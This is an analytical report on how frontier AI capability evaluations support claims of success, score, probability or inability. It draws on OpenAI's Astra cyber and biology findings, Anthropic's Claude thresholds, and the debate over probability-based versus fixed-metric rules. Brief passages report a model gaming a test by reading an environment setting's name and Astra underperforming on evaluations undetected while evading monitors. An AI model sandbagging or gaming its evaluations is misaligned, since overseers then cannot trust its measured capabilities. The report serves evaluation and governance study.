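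Costa also compared the old and new METR results for seven models that had both. A doubling on the old scale corresponded to a rise of about 2.3 times on the new one, though with so few models the true figure could be from 2.0 to 2.6. Forecasters therefore can't simply join the two series. METR's 196-day trend does combine them, using old results for models from before 2023.

Of the 71 quantitative measurements in the audit, 52 (73%) came from METR's current time-horizon programme. These measurements share tasks, estimates of how long the tasks take humans, and methods of analysis, so one mistake could affect the results for many models. Forecasters who use different curves, or panel members who have all seen the same chart, may agree mainly because they rely on the same measurements.

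## What an evaluation can claim under each choice

The same test results can support claims of very different strength. If an agent fails every run of a simulated cyberattack, its developer might report only the score, estimate the chance that the next model will succeed, or conclude that the model can't carry out such attacks, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

### Four forms of claim

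| Claim | Evidence needed | Hidden assumptions | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success: "the model did X" | a record of one success that others can check | no leaked answers, human help or grading error | proof that the success was not genuine |
| Score: "its score on metric *m* is below threshold *t*" | a test with fixed questions, tools and scoring | few, if the claim is only about this test in this set-up | a score above *t* when someone repeats the test in the same set-up |
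| Probability: "given this precursor state, the probability of *E* within horizon *h* is *p*" | outcomes of comparable earlier cases, or a tested theory of how the precursors lead to the event | the earlier cases resemble this one | many such forecasts that don't match how often the events happen |
| Inability: "the model cannot do X, or its successor will not" | failures despite strong elicitation, and a reason why other methods would fail too | testers saw the model's best performance, and there is no other route to X; for a successor, nothing important changes | one genuine success |

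A success shows that the model has the ability, even if it fails later. But it is little evidence of how reliably the model succeeds. If an agent completes a simulated attack in three of ten attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate is 30%, another tester has a 17% chance of seeing no successes in five attempts.

Some benchmark successes are weaker evidence of capability than they seem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to take control. OpenAI suspected that exposure to old flaws had inflated the score, so it built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's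 knowledge cutoff. On this test, Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

A failure is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when the test was more likely to reveal it. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model can do X, and the model then fails the test. If the test had a 95% chance of revealing the ability in a model that has it, the probability falls to 2%, but if that chance was only 20%, the probability is still 26%. Better elicitation therefore makes a failure more informative, but the evaluator has to estimate how good the elicitation was.

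Even a plain score can depend on how the evaluator counts refusals. In a test of 60 questions about practical problems in making biological weapons, Astra got 63% right, below OpenAI's threshold of 80%. But the model had refused to answer many of the questions fully. When OpenAI counted those refusals as correct, to get a cautious upper estimate, the score was 90%.

### From a low score to a safety claim

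To conclude that a model is safe because it scored below a threshold *t* on a test, an evaluator needs a further premise, such as "any model that could do X would score at least *t*".

OpenAI needed a premise of this kind for Astra's biology results. The company's highest risk level, Critical, covers models that can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new biological threat, or that can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. OpenAI couldn't test this directly, so it used four prediction tasks from ordinary biology. These are the best scores it reports for Astra, including a version trained not to refuse:

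| What the model predicts | Astra | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| how well altered virus shells package | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| how mutations change a human protein's function | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| which bat coronaviruses enter which mammals' cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| how a virus of bacteria will evolve (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Because Astra fell short on all four, OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical in biology. This follows only if a model that could design a dangerous pathogen would do well on at least one of these tasks. OpenAI says only that a low score on the protein task "may indicate" limited Critical capabilities. It also says that three of the four thresholds were difficult to set, and it chose those three partly through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

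OpenAI also calls its evaluations a lower bound on what the model can do. A score above the threshold would therefore show that the model had crossed it, but a score below the threshold wouldn't rule that out unless the evaluator could say how far the model's best performance might exceed its test score.

One test that OpenAI is retiring shows how a score can fail to reflect the ability being tested. The model had to find the one protein in a group of five that would bind to a target, without being told that there was only one. Some intermediate versions of the model inferred this from the name of a setting in the test environment. The finished Astra scored 0%, compared with 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

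High scores on related tests are also weaker evidence of a dangerous capability than success at the dangerous task itself. OpenAI explains in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that some evaluations can help rule out a model having reached a threshold, but a model that passes them has not necessarily reached it.

### The assumptions in *Declare and Justify*

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists three premises behind safety claims of this kind about a model that already exists: the evaluators have considered every relevant threat, any model that can do the dangerous task can also succeed at the test, and the evaluators have brought out the model's full ability.

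They think developers may be able to justify these premises when the danger is misuse by people. Evaluators can test a version without safety training and fine-tune it, while the public gets only monitored access, so the evaluators would know more about the model's abilities than an attacker could find out. A model that acts on its own is harder to assess, because it may find methods that people wouldn't think of, or deliberately do badly on the test. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could underperform on evaluations without being detected when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors.

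For a future model, evaluators can test only its predecessors, and the list grows to seven:

| Assumption about future models | Barnett and Thiergart's assessment |
|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every threat the next models could pose | may become justifiable for misuse, but not for models acting on their own |
| The tests are a good measure of the precursors | same difficulties as for existing models |
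| The dangerous ability requires the precursors | plausible in some cases, but nobody can show it rigorously |
| Evaluators bring out the precursors fully | same difficulties as for existing models |
| The gap in compute between precursor and danger is large enough for a warning | nobody can predict its size, or whether there is a gap |
| Evaluators track everything that improves models, including data and algorithms | may be feasible if developers have to report honestly |
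| Forecasts based on the tests are accurate enough | no track record, and perhaps too few model generations to build one |

A developer who says the next model will be safe because the current one lacks the precursors is relying on all seven assumptions. If each assumption independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all seven were true would be 48%. At 99% each, it would be 93%. If any assumption is false, the model may still be safe, but the test results don't show that it is.

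A forecaster who gives a probability can replace some of these yes-or-no assumptions with estimates. She doesn't need a precursor to be necessary if she knows how often the ability appears without it. In the invented example with precursors A and B, the event still happened in 2.5% of the runs without A, so she could report a 2.5% chance for such a run instead of calling it safe. But developers have few past cases from which to estimate this rate for dangerous abilities.

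Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions, with justifications that independent experts review. They say development of high-risk systems should stop if the justifications are inadequate. Applied strictly, this rule would stop such development now, since they think several of the assumptions can't currently be justified. Their proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, and whether to accept it depends partly on how one weighs the harm of a needless halt against the harm of a missed danger.

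### What OpenAI claimed about Astra

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not "rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

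In the August statement, OpenAI said that it could not make an inability claim. It did not claim a success or give a probability. A company that can rule out a danger only when the probability is below 5% would use the same words at 6% and at 90%. The statement would still have been correct if later tests had shown that Astra was far from Critical, so it is almost impossible to refute, and nobody can use it to score OpenAI as a forecaster.

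It was still useful as a trigger for precautions. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra may meet the threshold.

In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI said it now believed that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI based this on successful attacks. Without expert guidance, Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and had a working attack after 29 hours. Experts then noticed that this version lacked some of the browser's normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra also found, within 12 hours, a way to gain full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary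 user account.

These results show what Astra did to one browser and one operating system, but the threshold refers to "many" critical systems. OpenAI therefore also relied on judgement and on other tests, which gave mixed results. Irregular, a security company, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

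OpenAI's successes still count as evidence despite Irregular's failures, and differences in set-up may explain some of the difference in results. OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, whereas Irregular tested it without access to the public internet. Irregular's failures do weaken the inference that Astra would succeed against many targets because it succeeded against two. The Critical designation is a sensible precaution, but the published successes alone do not prove that Astra meets its literal definition.

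All three statements are about Astra itself, not a successor. The model was still in development in August, so they also served as a warning about the finished version, 27 days before its release. OpenAI had an earlier, cruder warning in February, when it released its first model treated as High in cybersecurity, one level below Critical. The company held back some large training runs for later versions of Astra until it had stricter safety requirements in place. *Path to Astra* does not say how likely those versions are to gain any particular new ability.

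### What Anthropic claimed about Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to its Transparency Hub (2026), a model at CB-1 could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons, while CB-2 concerns new ones. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2 (*System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026).

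The CB-2 finding is an inability claim about the present model. Anthropic argues that Opus 5.5 differs only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still has several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. These weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can replace scarce human experts. The argument depends on attackers being unable to get around them, for example by checking the model's work or dividing a project into smaller pieces.

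Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 is far from replacing the company's scientists and engineers. It also reports that its internal measures do not show that AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of AI development. The second finding is a score claim about work already done. A new model could greatly speed up research without having affected such a measure by the time it is released.

METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 over ten business days before its release. It asked whether using the new model would now dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic and, separately, whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR describes its evaluation as preliminary and did not set out to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold.

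Anthropic cleared two smaller models partly by comparing them with Opus 5.5. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93 on a capability index that combines many tests, and Opus 5.5 scored 169.12. Since Opus 5.5 had not reached the higher thresholds, Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5.5 had not either. The premise that a model with less general ability also has less of each dangerous ability is usually reasonable, but it has exceptions. Claude Haiku 5.5, though much weaker overall, did better than Mythos 5.1 on part of a test of predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic found that Haiku 5.5 struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences.

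None of these findings shows what the next Claude model will be able to do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. If they do, a modest difference between two existing models is poor evidence about the next one.

### What frameworks require

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the baseline requirements of several laws. It is the company's official safety framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and it publicly summarizes the framework OpenAI maintains under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. It covers risks such as a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths, or to a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident.

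In it, OpenAI defines capability tiers for each type of risk and sets score levels in advance that indicate when a model may have reached a new tier. It says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model. Before accepting a risk, it applies "appropriate safety margins", which it illustrates with an example rather than a number. When it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it has treated the model as if it had. The August statement about Astra followed this practice.

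OpenAI also has to record why it considers a risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. This comes close to what Barnett and Thiergart ask for, though they want outside experts to review a published list. A margin without a stated size is harder to check, because two people could both follow the rule and disagree about whether a model is too close to the next tier.

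OpenAI's older policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines the High and Critical levels. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI is rewriting the policy because models are approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. Google's framework uses alert thresholds to tie the safety buffer more directly to the testing schedule.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in February 2026, puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of the company's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes the change. Anthropic publishes regular risk reports, and if a new model is significantly more capable, the company must discuss how the model affects the previous report.

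### Should rules use probabilities or fixed metrics?

A rule based on a probability can use all the evidence, including evidence that a yes-or-no threshold leaves out. In June, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A regulator told only that the model was "below CB-2" would have missed this change, which a rise in the estimated probability from, say, 5% to 35% would have shown.

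Fixed tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI has retired the tests it used to decide whether a model was High in cybersecurity. If a law had named those tests, someone would now have to choose replacements, which would again require judgement.

The main argument for fixed metrics is that other people can check them. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) argues that a capability threshold should be convenient to measure, closely tied to a threat, and clear enough that experts can agree from the results whether a model has crossed it. People should argue about the threshold while they are designing the evaluation, not when a release depends on the answer. For this reason, the paper recommends capability thresholds over risk thresholds.

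An overall assessment is much harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, relied partly on a confidential document. That document included an internal review and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research. The public cannot check this evidence and has to trust METR.

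In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so everything depends on trust. In *Claude Opus 5*, he complains that models have saturated Anthropic's tests of autonomy and that the company is now "going on vibes".

Thresholds written in words leave room for discretion too. In 2026, Anthropic changed the CB-2 threshold from significantly helping threat actors to being able to substitute for scarce human expertise. In a passage of the Claude Opus 4.8 system card that ConductAtlas reproduces, Anthropic called this a clarification of its original intent. Mowshowitz replies in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and therefore weakens the policy. On his reading, a model could greatly help an attacker in some other way and still not meet it. Anthropic says its arguments about past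 models would work under either wording, but his objection also covers models that could fall between the two definitions.

Developers can game either kind of rule. If the rule uses a fixed metric, a developer can train a model to do badly on the test or put less effort into elicitation. If the rule uses a probability, the developer can report a lower number, because proper scoring rules reward honesty only when the forecaster cares about nothing but the score. Suppose a rule requires expensive safeguards at 10%, and a developer who believes the probability is 15% reports 9%. Under the Brier score, this raises the expected penalty by only 0.06², or 0.0036, which is trivial compared with the cost of a delay.

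Outsiders would also struggle to show that the developer's forecasts were too low. If events given a 9% probability actually happened 15% of the time, outsiders would need about 165 independent forecasts with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No company releases that many frontier models. A regulator could instead ask forecasters with no stake in the release and score them on many smaller questions, but those forecasters would need access to the developer's confidential results.

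For now, fixed tests are the better triggers, because nobody has shown that probabilities for dangerous abilities are well calibrated. A rule could still require a developer to publish a probability before each large training run, along with the measurements and assumptions behind it. If the fixed test missed a dangerous ability, the published forecast would show whether the developer had expected it. Over several years, such forecasts would also supply some of the track record that Barnett and Thiergart found missing.
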